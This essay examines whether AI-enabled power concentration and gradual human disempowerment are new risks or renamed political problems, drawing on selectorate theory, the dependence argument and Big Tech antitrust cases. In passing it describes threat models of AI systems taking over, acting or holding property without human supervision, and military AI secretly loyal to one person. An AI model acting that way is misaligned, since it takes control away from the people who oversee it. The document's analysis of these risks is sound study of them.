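# Whether AI power concentration and human disempowerment are new risks or old political problems renamed

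## The terms, and four things "new" could mean

Researchers and governments that study the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) usually sort them by cause. Until recently, most of the severe risks they listed had one of three causes: AI systems that pursue goals nobody meant them to have (misalignment), people who use AI to do harm (misuse), and accidents. Since 2025, a number of lists have also included the concentration of power in a small group of people who control AI and the gradual loss of influence by people in general. Critics answer that both are old political problems under new labels, or that neither should count as a catastrophic risk. The dispute is hard to settle because the people in it mean different things by "new".

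### The usual categories

In misuse, the AI system may work exactly as designed, and the harm comes from a person's intention, such as building a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the intentions may be good. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) gives the example of a system that finds an unexpected way to maximise its formal objective, satisfying its instructions while defeating their purpose. "Accident" is the loosest term. It covers any harm from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road, so it includes misalignment.

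Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, described dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach. They argued that this approach misses a great deal because it covers only the last step before the harm. Their example is the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. The car detected the victim early enough to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive system would look bad beside competitors' cars and felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. Zwetsloot and Dafoe proposed adding a "structural" perspective, which means examining how a technology changes people's incentives and surroundings. On that view, AI can damage a society even if nobody obviously misuses it and nothing malfunctions.

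### The two additions

The fullest definition of power concentration comes from *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the researcher Rose Hadshar for 80,000 Hours, which advises people on how to use their careers to work on pressing problems. Hadshar defines AI-enabled power concentration as a situation in which a small number of people make all of the important decisions about the future. She grants that power is already very unequal, with almost six billion people living in countries without free and fair elections, but she considers it still substantially spread out. For example, Walmart, the company with the largest revenue, takes in about 0.6% of world output. Even a successful coup against one government would not meet her definition by itself, since no single institution today makes all the important decisions.

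She describes three routes, which could reinforce each other. People could seize institutions outright, for example with military AI systems that are secretly loyal to one person. Some people could grow rich enough to sway or bypass governments. And most people could lose the ability to understand what is happening and to act together against it. In her post introducing the profile, *New 80k problem profile*, Hadshar more loosely describes a small group with huge amounts of unchecked power over everyone else, and warns that there is no consensus yet on how to think about the risk. Some people she has talked to worry about one ruler, others about hundreds or thousands. Most of the arguments about the subject require only the looser version, in which a small group controls most important decisions with little check from anyone else.

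In *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues set out the other addition. In their account, people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, as AI takes over the work these run on. This requires neither a sudden leap in capability nor any plotting by AI systems. Eventually humans are "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes". In relative disempowerment, the milder form, people are comfortable and even richer, but their share of economic decisions shrinks. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. A central idea is implicit alignment, which means that institutions track human interests because humans run them, independently of how people vote or what they buy. The paper argues in six steps from the erosion of this alignment to an existential catastrophe, meaning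 extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

The same six researchers published a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in July 2025, titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. Its abstract ties implicit alignment to human "preferences" instead of "interests", the word used in the January abstract. The change fits the definition of alignment they had used from the start, which is the degree to which a system satisfies what humans want.

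The two additions differ most clearly in who benefits. In Hadshar's example, executives at an invented company, Apex AI, end up steering a government council because their systems draft most of its proposals and filter its information. The executives gain at the expense of nearly everyone else. In Kulveit and colleagues' extreme case, almost all economic activity serves AI operations and goals that are irrelevant to humans. Even shareholders and presidents could lose their influence, so perhaps nobody benefits, unless one counts the AI systems. A coup also requires people who plot it, while gradual disempowerment requires only that firms and governments each do what competition rewards.

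Hadshar does not claim a clean boundary between AI power concentration and human disempowerment. The pressures that could disempower all humans could also disempower most of them and leave a few in control. If wages collapsed and governments came to depend on taxes from AI companies, both descriptions would fit until it became clear whether the companies' owners were still in control.

### How the labels spread

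Hadshar published her profile in April 2025 and updated it in December. An abstract under her name, probably of the April text, centres on "power grabs" by people who control AI. The December version covers the economic and informational routes alongside power grabs. 80,000 Hours had previously relied on a 2022 article which, according to Qureshi (2025) in *New 80,000 Hours problem profile on the risks of power-seeking AI*, highlighted misaligned power-seeking as the main concern. 80,000 Hours now lists both extreme power concentration and power-seeking AI systems among its "core problems", and gradual disempowerment a tier lower, among "emerging priorities".

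Others took up the ideas under different headings. Grey and Segerie (September 2025) class both as "systemic risks" and move accidents to a list of factors that make every other risk worse. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) reproduces guidance that the AI company Anthropic wrote for its model Claude. In it, Anthropic counts among the most catastrophic outcomes a global takeover by AI systems, or by a group of humans, including its own employees, who use AI to seize power illegitimately. Adoption has been uneven, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review, sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. In a summary by IISD, a sustainable-development institute, the systemic category covers labour markets and human autonomy but has no separate entry for concentrated power.

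*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of how widely experts share the concern. It reports a three-round survey from late 2025 in which 272 experts rated risks anonymously, read each other's reasons and could revise their ratings. "Power centralization" came fourth of 24 risks for severity, at 3.47 on a five-point scale; the top three each scored 3.49. On average, the experts who rated it put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 at 18% if nobody took extra precautions and 11% with pragmatic ones.

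These numbers are less informative about the present dispute than they look. The definition shown to the experts ranged from concentrated power to "inequitable distribution of benefits and increased societal inequality". An expert who fears a permanent dictatorship and one who expects the rich to get richer could both have given it a high rating. The survey also defined catastrophe broadly, as more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. It does establish that the category is now part of mainstream expert opinion, but in a form that includes ordinary inequality.

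### Two objections and an argument

The renaming objection is that "power concentration" and "gradual disempowerment" are new names for old problems, chiefly monopoly, surveillance, inequality and rule by technical experts. On this view, the new terms mostly cut newcomers off from what scholars and activists have learned over generations of studying these problems.

The dilution objection is that adding the two categories blurs or weakens the idea of catastrophic AI risk. Almost any political grievance is in some way about power, so a list that included them all would no longer identify the dangers that need exceptional treatment. Disputes over what "safety" should cover fall under this objection.

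Defenders of the two categories rely mainly on the dependence argument. Institutions serve people largely because they need people's work and cooperation. For example, a government funded by taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep workers healthy and reasonably content. AI could end that need, which, according to this argument, no earlier technology has done.

### Four senses of "new"

People who say that a danger is new, or deny it, may have any of four things in mind.

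1. A new name only. The thing itself is unchanged, and so is whatever people already know about it.
2. A larger amount of an old thing, such as a monopoly with more customers or a police force with more cameras.
3. A new mechanism with a familiar result. People end up where earlier people have ended up, by a road that did not exist before.
4. A difference in kind. The change removes a limit that held in every earlier case.

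The early factory was new in some of these senses and old in others. Hadshar cites it as a past shift of power from landowners to capitalists and towards the industrialising countries. A sceptic in 1830 could, with some reason, have called "the factory system" a new name for masters and servants, since many weavers had long worked at home for merchants who owned the yarn. But the amounts had changed, with hundreds of people now working for one mill owner. The mechanism had changed as well. Powered machines set the pace of work, and owning them brought the kind of influence that owning land once had. The result, a propertied few with power over many who had to work for them, would have been familiar to a medieval tenant.

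Whether the factory was a difference in kind depends on which limit one means. Steam freed manufacturing from the limits of muscle, wind and falling water, but owners still needed people. Kulveit and colleagues write that earlier machines either made workers more efficient or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, and people moved into other work. A claim that something differs in kind therefore has to name the limit. For AI, the limit at issue is that everyone who has held power so far has needed many other people to work and obey.

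People debating AI often don't say which sense of "new" they mean. *Why They Disagree* (2025) sorts speakers' arguments about AI risk into types. Four speakers argued that the real risk is the amplification of social and economic harms, which is a claim about amount. Seven argued that concentrated AI would give its controllers an unprecedented capacity to monitor and control entire populations. That could mean much more surveillance or the removal of some old limit on it, and the two readings need different evidence. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, separate new from old more explicitly. They call two dangers of an AI race between the United States and China, being overtaken and starting a war, "new versions of old concerns", and treat only the loss of control to AI itself as new. Yet their discussion of war includes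 handing nuclear launch decisions to machines, which is clearly a new mechanism, so a concern they call old can still include a good deal that is new.

Hadshar's profile also claims differences in both amount and kind. She writes that AI could automate many types of labour at once, where earlier machines automated a few, which is a difference in amount. Her claim that strikes and uprisings would lose their force because people would have no valuable labour to withhold describes a difference in kind, and it could be false even if the first claim is true.

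Each sense of "new" calls for a different response. If only the name is new, competition law, labour law and constitutional checks need no revision. If an old problem has grown, it calls for more of the same measures. A new mechanism can fall outside rules that legislators wrote for the old one. A difference in kind is the most serious possibility, because it could take away the leverage people used to win those rules.

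### Holding both objections, and who said it first

The renaming objection concerns whether the danger is new, and the dilution objection concerns whether it belongs with the catastrophic ones. One person can consistently hold both. A competition lawyer might think that an AI monopoly is a monopoly like any other, and also that listing it next to an engineered pandemic defeats the purpose of a list of catastrophes. But the objections need separate answers, because an old danger can be catastrophic, as nuclear war is, and many new harms are minor. If a defender proved that AI removes an ancient limit, that would answer the renaming objection without showing how bad the result would be. Dilution could be answered by proving that a permanent dictatorship would be as terrible as a plague, but the defender would still need to show that a dictatorship that runs on AI differs from the others.

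Whether a claim is true doesn't depend on who made it first. In 2019, Zwetsloot and Dafoe listed monopolistic markets, the displacement of labour and the erosion of privacy among AI's possible structural harms, and credited other researchers with making the connection. Kulveit and colleagues take the phrase "worker-replacing technological change" from a 2018 paper by the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. These dates matter for assigning credit and for deciding whose work to read before proposing a remedy, but they have no bearing on whether AI will end the need for human workers.

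If people have made a prediction before and been wrong, that is some evidence against it. Forecasts that machines would leave people without work have been wrong before. 80,000 Hours acknowledges this in a note to the profile, saying that after past automation people shifted to work that complemented the machines, and that they may do so again. It adds that people would no longer have this option if AI became cheaper and better than humans at most or all tasks, which the leading AI companies are aiming for.

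## The case for a difference in kind: societies would stop needing people

The idea that rulers depend on their subjects is much older than AI. Around 1550 the French writer Étienne de La Boétie asked, in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, how one man, often a feeble one, could dominate millions. He answered that a tyrant has only the eyes and arms that his subjects lend him, and that he would fall without violence if they stopped lending them. La Boétie also noticed that a tyrant does not need everyone equally. Half a dozen people have his ear, some six hundred profit under them, and those six hundred give posts to six thousand more.

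Nearly two centuries later, David Hume wrote in *Of the First Principles of Government* that "Force is always on the side of the governed", so rulers have only opinion to support them. He thought this was as true of military despotisms as of free governments. A Roman emperor might drive his ordinary subjects like animals, but he still had to win over his own guard. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973), the political scientist Gene Sharp based a theory of resistance on the same idea. He argued that the sources of a ruler's power, including skills, material resources and the ability to punish, all depend on the obedience of many people, who can withdraw it.

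All three writers assumed that force requires people. Hume's premise holds because the governed outnumber their governors and the governors have nobody else to fight for them. An AI army could make the premise false.

### How many supporters a ruler needs

Selectorate theory adds some arithmetic. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs in order to stay. A leader with a budget R divides it between public goods, which benefit everyone and cost P, and private rewards g for each of the W members of the coalition:

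R = P + W × g

If a leader has 1,000 to give away and the coalition is ten generals, each general can have 100, which he would usually value more than a clinic. With a coalition of 10,000, each member would get only 0.1, and a clinic is better value. A leader who needs many supporters therefore buys public goods out of self-interest. The size of the selectorate, S, also matters. A supporter who deserts to a challenger has roughly a W/S chance of a place in the next coalition, where W is the coalition's size. When W is small and S is large, desertion is risky, so the leader can spend less to keep supporters loyal.

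AI could shrink W, the group whose support a leader needs to stay in power. A dictator has to reward generals and police chiefs because their units could depose him, and he would need fewer of them if machines did the units' work. In a democracy, election law keeps W large, and a voter without a job counts as much as one with a job. Selectorate theory therefore implies that AI could worsen government directly in a dictatorship, but in a democracy only if somebody first stopped honouring elections.

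### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea from rulers to whole economies and cultures. The first of their six claims is that large social systems such as markets and governments are fairly well aligned with what people want, although nothing guarantees this. They do not mean that these systems are just, and note that markets have supported trades most people now find repugnant. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with almost all of their argument but thinks "fairly" is generous. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), he writes that societies are often terrible at satisfying people and get by because there is so much surplus to waste.

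The second claim is that the systems stay aligned because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems need human labour and thought to run. This need is the source of implicit alignment. In Kulveit and colleagues' example, farmers, hauliers and baristas provide coffee mostly for their own ends, without having to care about the drinker, and customers mostly have money because they do useful work themselves. Similarly, cultural ideas need people to hold them and pass them on, so beliefs that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. Deliberate steering and implicit alignment are hard to separate in practice, since a strike, for example, is deliberate but works only because the employer needs the work.

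The argument depends mostly on the third claim, that systems which rely less on human labour and thought will also be harder for people to influence, deliberately or otherwise, and may drift away from what people want. An obvious objection is that existing systems have taken people's property, revoked their rights and organised genocides, all while depending on people. Kulveit and colleagues concede this, but reply that dependence still gave people some influence, and that systems eventually collapsed if they failed to support basic human needs. With AI, "even these fundamental limits would no longer be guaranteed". This is a claim about a difference in kind, since it identifies a limit that AI would remove. But the limit is weak. Millions of people can die before a system collapses, and a regime can depend on most of its people while it murders a minority it has decided it can do without.

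Mowshowitz objects that the third claim leaves out people's ability to rebel physically. That seems a fair criticism of the wording, but Kulveit and colleagues address revolt later, when they discuss armies and police.

The fourth claim is that where a system rewards results that are bad for people, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than human staff do. Such incentives already exist. Online platforms, for example, have tested and tuned their content until it is close to addictive.

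According to the fifth claim, the influence that systems have on each other can spread damage as easily as correct it. A healthy government might correct a bad economy, and voters might correct a bad government, but tobacco companies spent decades using their money to shape both policy and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also move the problem to another. If the state supports everyone out of taxes on AI, people keep an income, but they have lost their economic leverage over the state and now depend on it for money.

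The sixth claim is that if several systems drift at once, people will end up disempowered, and perhaps unable to feed themselves. The step from losing influence to losing food seems the least well supported. It requires that AI systems, or whoever directs them, compete with people for land and energy, and that nobody can stop them. Mowshowitz thinks the argument also needs a seventh premise, that firms and governments will increasingly let AI systems act without human control because those that keep control will lose to those that don't.

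The first three claims are the dependence argument itself, and the other three are about how much damage would follow. Someone could accept that AI would end an ancient form of protection and still doubt that this would lead to extinction.

### The intelligence curse and the future of democracy

Drago and Laine (2025) give the most economic version of the argument in *The Intelligence Curse*. They argue that states and large companies care about ordinary people because people bring in a return, through taxes or profits, and affect whether the powerful stay in power, through votes or credible threats. A state builds schools because educated workers produce more, and a technology company does its engineers' laundry because it is afraid of losing them. Once AI can do the work, the return disappears, and so does the reason to invest in people. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse,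 after the "resource curse", the tendency, with notable exceptions, of states that depend on oil or minerals to neglect their citizens. They expect the AI version to be stronger, because oil runs out, which gives oil states a reason to develop other industries, and because those states still need people to pump the oil, guard it and administer the proceeds.

A common reply is that people will always want other people to do certain jobs, such as teaching. Drago and Laine answer that parents may still want human teachers, but nobody would have an incentive to fund the schools. But parents who want schools can vote for them, so the incentive disappears only if votes have already stopped mattering.

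*Is democracy a fad?* (Garfinkel, 2021) had earlier applied similar reasoning to democracy. It draws on a theory from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson that industrialisation made democracy easier for elites to accept and more dangerous for them to refuse. Landowners had much to fear from voters, because a government can divide up an estate and the fields will still grow crops. Factories are harder to divide, and their owners can threaten to build elsewhere. Factory owners also gained from an educated workforce, and they had more to fear from city crowds and armed conscripts.

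Garfinkel expects automation to reverse both effects. Strikes and resistance to conscription would lose their force, and machines might suppress protests better than people can. Elites would also have more to lose from democracy. Most people might live on welfare payments while others lived on investments, with little visible connection between wealth and merit, so voters might well demand radical redistribution. Drago and Laine stress that the powerful would gain nothing from ordinary people. Garfinkel concludes that a return to dictatorship, the usual form of government for most of the five thousand years that states have existed, is more likely than not, but he warns that theories about why democracy spread are very hard to confirm.

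The National Interest's *When the Robots Rise* makes much the same forecast, in which democracy loses the middle class that sustained it and deep inequality then undermines elites' support for it. In *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* (2021), the political scientist Carles Boix agrees that AI may widen the gap between capital and most labour and so destabilise democracies, but he thinks that economic growth and democratic governments' ability to respond may soften the effects. Much of the disagreement is about whether democracy is mainly a product of economic conditions, as in Garfinkel's account, or can also reshape those conditions before they destroy it.

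### Five things that people supply

Societies depend on people in at least five ways: as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and consumers. AI would need different abilities to end each kind of dependence, and some could end long before others.

Work is the most familiar reason societies need people. In her profile for 80,000 Hours, Hadshar notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to run. Leaders of such projects, she adds, have to convince their workers that what they are doing is at least acceptable. To end this dependence, AI would have to do nearly every task in a chain of production, including the physical ones, for less than a person costs. If it did nine tasks in ten, the people doing the tenth could still halt production and might earn more than before. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise at first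 as automation spreads, then collapse before it is complete. Individual strikes could fail much sooner, because an employer can get through a few weeks with only a tolerable substitute for the strikers.

Taxpayers could lose their importance long before AI could do everything, provided that AI companies earned large enough profits and the government could tax them. Drago and Laine suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied 11.5% of revenue in the average member state of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, whereas oil supplies about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Mowshowitz doubts that the link between taxation and representation is crucial, and alludes to Mitt Romney's remark, in the 2012 American presidential campaign, about the 47% who pay no income tax. Those people kept the vote, but many of them were also workers, soldiers and customers,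 so their case shows only that people can safely lose one kind of leverage while they have the others.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that armed forces restrain a government because it cannot do too much harm to the population its soldiers come from, and because soldiers can refuse orders. An AI force that removed these restraints would have to find opponents, defeat or deter them, and obey, but it would not have to replace the whole army. Hadshar points to coups in which a few battalions were enough because the other units stayed out of the way, so a small automated force loyal to one person might suffice. However, machines that reliably refused unlawful orders would be a better safeguard than many human armies have been. Drago and Laine observe that code might restrict military AI more tightly than social norms restrict officers, and they leave open whether coups would become easier overall.

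Officials have discretion in how they apply the law, and they can delay, leak or resign. To replace them, a government would need AI that could dependably handle casework and draft and interpret rules, with hardly any staff to check the results. Kulveit and colleagues expect that this could reduce petty corruption and make public services more efficient. But AI systems under firm control would also not build their own power base or object on grounds of conscience, which would appeal to an aspiring dictator at least as much as to a reformer.

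Consumers' influence depends mostly on their income, which for most people comes from work. Consumer spending is around 70% of American GDP, so if wages collapsed and nothing replaced them, companies would have to find other customers. Drago and Laine think companies would sell to each other, to states and to the very rich, who might want territory, security or a colony on Mars. Such an economy is possible because it would need only a small number of buyers. Payments from the state could keep ordinary people buying, but their influence as consumers would then depend on whoever set the payments.

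A government might finance itself from AI profits and still rely on human police. Its citizens would lose some leverage but keep the kind that probably matters most in a crisis. For governments to stop needing people's cooperation altogether, AI would have to replace at least workers, soldiers and officials, and most of the uncertainty is about whether it can replace them all.

### A ruler's sums

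Suppose a ruler spends 10 on a citizen's health and schooling, which makes her more productive, and she pays 15 more in tax than she otherwise would. The ruler is 5 better off, so he has a reason to spend the money even if he dislikes her, unless he would pay 5 to see her go without. If automation then cuts her earning power and the extra tax falls from 15 to 3, the same spending leaves him 7 worse off.

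He no longer has a financial motive to spend the 10, but he will still spend it if his other reasons are worth more than 7 to him. He may need her vote. The law may entitle her to treatment and a school place, and a court may enforce it. He may believe that decent rulers look after the sick, or be fond of her, or fear that she and her neighbours will revolt. Before automation, he would have spent the 10 without any of these reasons.

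Several of the protections citizens have against rulers depend on rulers needing other people, such as soldiers and officials. Rulers fear revolt while soldiers might side with the crowd. A court order has little effect unless officials carry it out, and a vote counts only while somebody will remove a ruler who ignores the result. Norms and affection do not depend on leverage, but citizens cannot enforce them.

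The sums could also change in her favour. If AI doctors and tutors cut the cost of her care from 10 to 2, the ruler makes a profit again, because she brings in 3. If automation makes him a hundred times richer, he may hardly notice a loss of 7. Drago and Laine reply that states compete. They cite *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), by McInnes and colleagues, for the view that a state can keep only those social arrangements that let it compete with other states. A state that spends heavily on people who bring in nothing has less left for data centres and weapons than a rival that does not. This is a serious point while the spending is a large share of what the state has, but it is much weaker if AI makes every state so rich that the share becomes negligible.

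Losing one motive for treating people well therefore does not prove that rulers will treat them badly. Drago conceded on the Limitless Podcast that governments and companies might keep caring about people even without the incentive to do so. In their essays, Drago and Laine attribute states' better treatment of people over the past few centuries to Enlightenment moral and political ideas, greater wealth, and incentives. They expect AI to remove the incentives, add to the wealth and affect the ideas in some complicated way. Hadshar also suggests that the powerful might let everyone share in an enormous surplus, and that rulers who were certain of keeping power would have less reason to censor or torture anyone. She doesn't find these grounds for hope especially convincing, but she thinks they deserve some weight.

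People have also been treated cruelly because others needed their work. Slaveholders needed their slaves' labour, and lords who were short of workers tied peasants to the land. People whose work nobody wants would at least be safe from that kind of coercion.

The argument does support a narrower conclusion. As long as rulers need people, extreme mistreatment also hurts the rulers, which may eventually force a change. Mowshowitz describes this as the chance to say "whoops" and replace a system that has failed badly enough. If nobody needed people, good treatment might well continue, but it would depend on the goodwill of those in charge and on rules they could rewrite. People would have little power to restore it if it ended.

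### Would owning the machines protect people?

If people own the companies that own the machines, they could live on dividends instead of wages, much as landowners once lived on rent. In a reply to Kulveit and colleagues that Mowshowitz quotes, the economist Tyler Cowen expects a fairly decentralised future with many checks and balances and "plenty of human ownership to boot".

The landed aristocracy is a discouraging precedent for relying on ownership to keep power. At the start of the Industrial Revolution it owned most of the capital and controlled the political system, and the new factories, canals and railways all needed large investments. Yet within a century or two it was at best a minor force. Those who doubt that ownership would protect people think the same causes would apply again. The most valuable capital changed from farmland to factories, and landowners often failed to make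 the switch. Much of the growth took place in new firms that financed themselves from profits, so outsiders had trouble buying in. Investors also had less say over a business than the managers who understood it, and that gap would be far wider if the managers were AI systems working faster than any shareholder could follow.

Even small losses would add up. If the original owners' share of the economy shrinks by 1% with each round of investment, it is 0.99ⁿ of its starting value after n rounds, and drops below half at the 69th. If newcomers instead take half of the original owners' share each round, that share falls from 100% to about 3% after five rounds. The original owners could then have very little influence and still be richer than before, since 3% of an economy that had grown a hundredfold would be three times what they started with.

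The best reply is that the newcomers who gained wealth in the Industrial Revolution were people. Wealth passed from landowners to manufacturers and, to some extent, workers, so humanity's share stayed at 100%. For that share to fall, AI systems would have to own property, or control it without effective supervision. A company has no obvious reason to build an AI system that keeps the profits for itself, and courts could refuse to recognise the system's ownership. Mowshowitz expects people to set AI systems free anyway, because an owner who insists on approving decisions will lose to one who doesn't. Owners might plausibly give up decisions for this reason, but they are less likely to give up profits. Shareholders today approve very few of a company's decisions and still receive their dividends, because courts and officials uphold their rights. Ownership would protect people only while courts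 and officials upheld it, so it cannot replace people's hold over the state.

Drago and Laine predict nearly the opposite of what happened to the aristocracy. They argue that talent is currently hard to buy because it is scarce, investors struggle to recognise it, and talented people often care about something other than pay. Anyone with enough computer chips could copy a talented AI worker, so spending money would produce results much more reliably. Whoever held capital when AI replaced labour would then have a permanent advantage, and newcomers could no longer rise through their own work.

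People with little capital would lose their wages and receive few dividends whoever collected the profits, so it hardly matters to them which forecast is right. The dispute matters more for deciding whether power concentration or gradual disempowerment is the more likely danger.

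## Monopoly: frontier AI as the next stage of Big Tech's market power

Some critics think the people who might use AI to concentrate power are already familiar to competition lawyers. *Confronting Tech Power* (2023), a report by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, argued that "There is no AI without Big Tech". Big Tech here chiefly means Google, Apple, Facebook, Amazon and Microsoft. Companies of this size hold the data and computing power that AI needs. They also have what AI Now called a geopolitical advantage, because politicians who see AI as a race with China are reluctant to restrain American companies. AI Now described start-ups as "barnacles on the hull of Big Tech" that rent its servers and compete to be bought by it.

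Two years later, in *Artificial Power*, AI Now found that the list of important companies had hardly changed. It named Microsoft, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI, along with OpenAI, backed by Microsoft, and Anthropic, backed by Amazon and Google. It wrote that AI "rehashes an old playbook". But AI Now doesn't fully accept the renaming objection, since it adds that AI "introduces new dynamics and accelerants". It seems to mean mostly that AI deepens existing inequalities and hides the reasons for decisions from the people they affect.

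In *The AI Octopus*, which Project Syndicate published in January 2024, the law professor Eric Posner likened the large technology companies to the "money trust" of the late nineteenth century, the group of banks that financed American industry and colluded with it. An oil company could monopolise oil, but banks could push for mergers in any industry because every industry needed credit. If AI becomes an input to every industry, its suppliers would have at least as much reach as the banks had. Posner noted that seven technology companies made up 30% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, while banks at their peak in the 1920s had accounted for 16–19%.

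Posner expects economic concentration and corporate political power that "dwarfs anything that came before", which is a claim about how much power companies will have. He bases it partly on collusion. In 2010, for example, several technology companies settled a case in which the Justice Department accused them of agreeing not to poach each other's engineers. The case is good evidence that executives in this industry have been willing to collude, but it doesn't show that they are colluding over AI.

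### Why few companies build the best models

The economics don't depend on anyone's bad behaviour. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, start from the costs of a foundation model, a large AI model that people can adapt to many uses. Training one is very expensive, while answering one more question costs little. If training costs F, each answer costs c, and the company sells q answers, the average cost of an answer is:

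average cost = F/q + c

Suppose training costs $1 billion and each answer costs one cent to produce. A company that sells 10 billion answers has an average cost of 11 cents, and one that sells 100 billion has an average cost of 2 cents. A newcomer with an equally good model but a tenth of the sales would lose 9 cents on every answer if it matched the larger company's break-even price.

The fixed cost has also been growing. Vipra and Korinek cite an estimate of over $100 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In April 2024 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that models then in training cost closer to $1 billion, and that he expected $5 billion to $10 billion in 2025 and 2026. Skilled researchers are scarce too, and the leading companies have become more secretive about their methods. Vipra and Korinek conclude that the frontier tends towards natural monopoly, in which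 one producer can serve the market more cheaply than several. They expect intense competition behind the frontier, where chips and engineers are easier to find.

Vipra and Korinek grant that the market may be large enough to keep more than one producer, despite its tendency toward monopoly. Customers who spend $200 billion a year can support several companies that each spend $10 billion on training. Models also become outdated much faster than the pipes and cables of a traditional natural monopoly. A water main lasts for decades, but an AI company has to keep paying for new models to stay ahead. That gives challengers repeated chances to overtake it, but only if they can raise billions of dollars.

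### Investment that comes back as revenue

Most of those billions have come from, or passed through, the companies that rent out computing power. The most detailed account is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a report by staff at the Federal Trade Commission, an American competition regulator, who obtained internal documents from five companies. According to public reports it cites, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, while Amazon had invested $8 billion and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic. The developers promised to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services. Anthropic reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion with Google, more than Google had invested in it.

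The FTC staff call this circular spending. Suppose a cloud company invests $4 billion in a developer, the developer spends all of it on the cloud company's servers, and running those servers costs $3 billion. The cloud company has bought a $4 billion stake for $3 billion, and it still owns the data centres. One cloud company observed in an internal document that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if its partner ran out of money. A start-up without such a backer has to pay for computing with money from investors who get none of it back as revenue.

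Some agreements also gave the cloud companies influence. At least one developer could not release a new model through its own service until it was available on its partner's cloud. Multiple agreements let the investor see or use the developer's technology, although all three investors were building competing models. The same company could therefore be a developer's shareholder, main supplier and rival.

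It is less clear how much control this amounts to. Amazon and Google reportedly hold non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in 2024. FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law, and Britain's competition authority closed its inquiries into both Anthropic partnerships. By 2025 AI Now was describing Microsoft and OpenAI as mutually dependent, with OpenAI free to use other cloud providers but still owing Microsoft 20% of its revenue.

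Big companies can also buy what they need. Google's AI work owes much to DeepMind, a laboratory it bought in 2014 for a reported $500 million or more. An FTC study counted 616 acquisitions between 2010 and 2019 that the five largest technology companies did not have to report to regulators in advance. A different kind of deal became common in 2024, when Microsoft, Amazon and Google each hired the leaders of an AI start-up (Inflection, Adept and Character.AI respectively) and licensed its technology without buying the company.

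### Old monopolies as a way into AI

The established platforms also have user data and, perhaps more importantly, the users themselves. Microsoft can put an AI assistant in its office software and Google can put one above its search results, so neither has to persuade many people to try a new product. AI Now argues that the cloud companies profit if computing stays scarce, because they control the supply, and also if it becomes cheap, because people use more of it. It points to a day in January 2025 when Nvidia's shares fell nearly 17% because of a cheap model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, while the shares of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. One day of trading is weak evidence, and a theory that fits both outcomes is hard to test, but investors seem to have thought that having the customers mattered more than having the best model.

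The Google search case is the clearest legal test so far. In August 2024, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, largely by paying companies such as Apple to make it the default. He decided on remedies in September 2025 and issued the final judgment that December. According to Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case*, he banned exclusive distribution deals for Google's AI products as well as for its search engine. He also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors, potentially including AI companies such as OpenAI. But he let Google keep Chrome and Android and continue paying for default placement, as long as the deals aren't exclusive.

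In *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work*, Sharma (2026) doubts that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic will erode Google's power much without further policy. Shortly after the judgment, Apple agreed to build Google's Gemini model into Siri in a deal worth billions of dollars. Mehta had accepted that nobody could outbid Google for default placement.

Both sides have appealed. In its May 2026 brief, Google argued that AI companies should get no data, because their products "did not even exist" in the period the case covered and because the companies are succeeding without help, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026). By then the remedies had been in force for over three months, but Google had not yet had to hand over any data because a technical committee was still working out the terms. The government and the states want tougher remedies, and the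 states have asked the appeals court to ban payments for default placement, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. The Justice Department and Google have jointly asked for a hearing as early as December 9.

The case is some of the best evidence for the renaming objection. A company that monopolised an older market is using the same payments and default settings to distribute AI, and a judge could extend his order to AI under a law from 1890.

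### The market in late 2026

Chips remain the most concentrated layer that AI companies buy from directly. Nvidia took in $96.2 billion in the quarter to July 26, 2026, more than double its revenue a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion* (2026). Its position depends partly on CUDA, a software platform that works only with Nvidia's chips and that millions of developers have learned to use. Google, Amazon and Microsoft design their own chips, but customers can only rent them through those companies' clouds.

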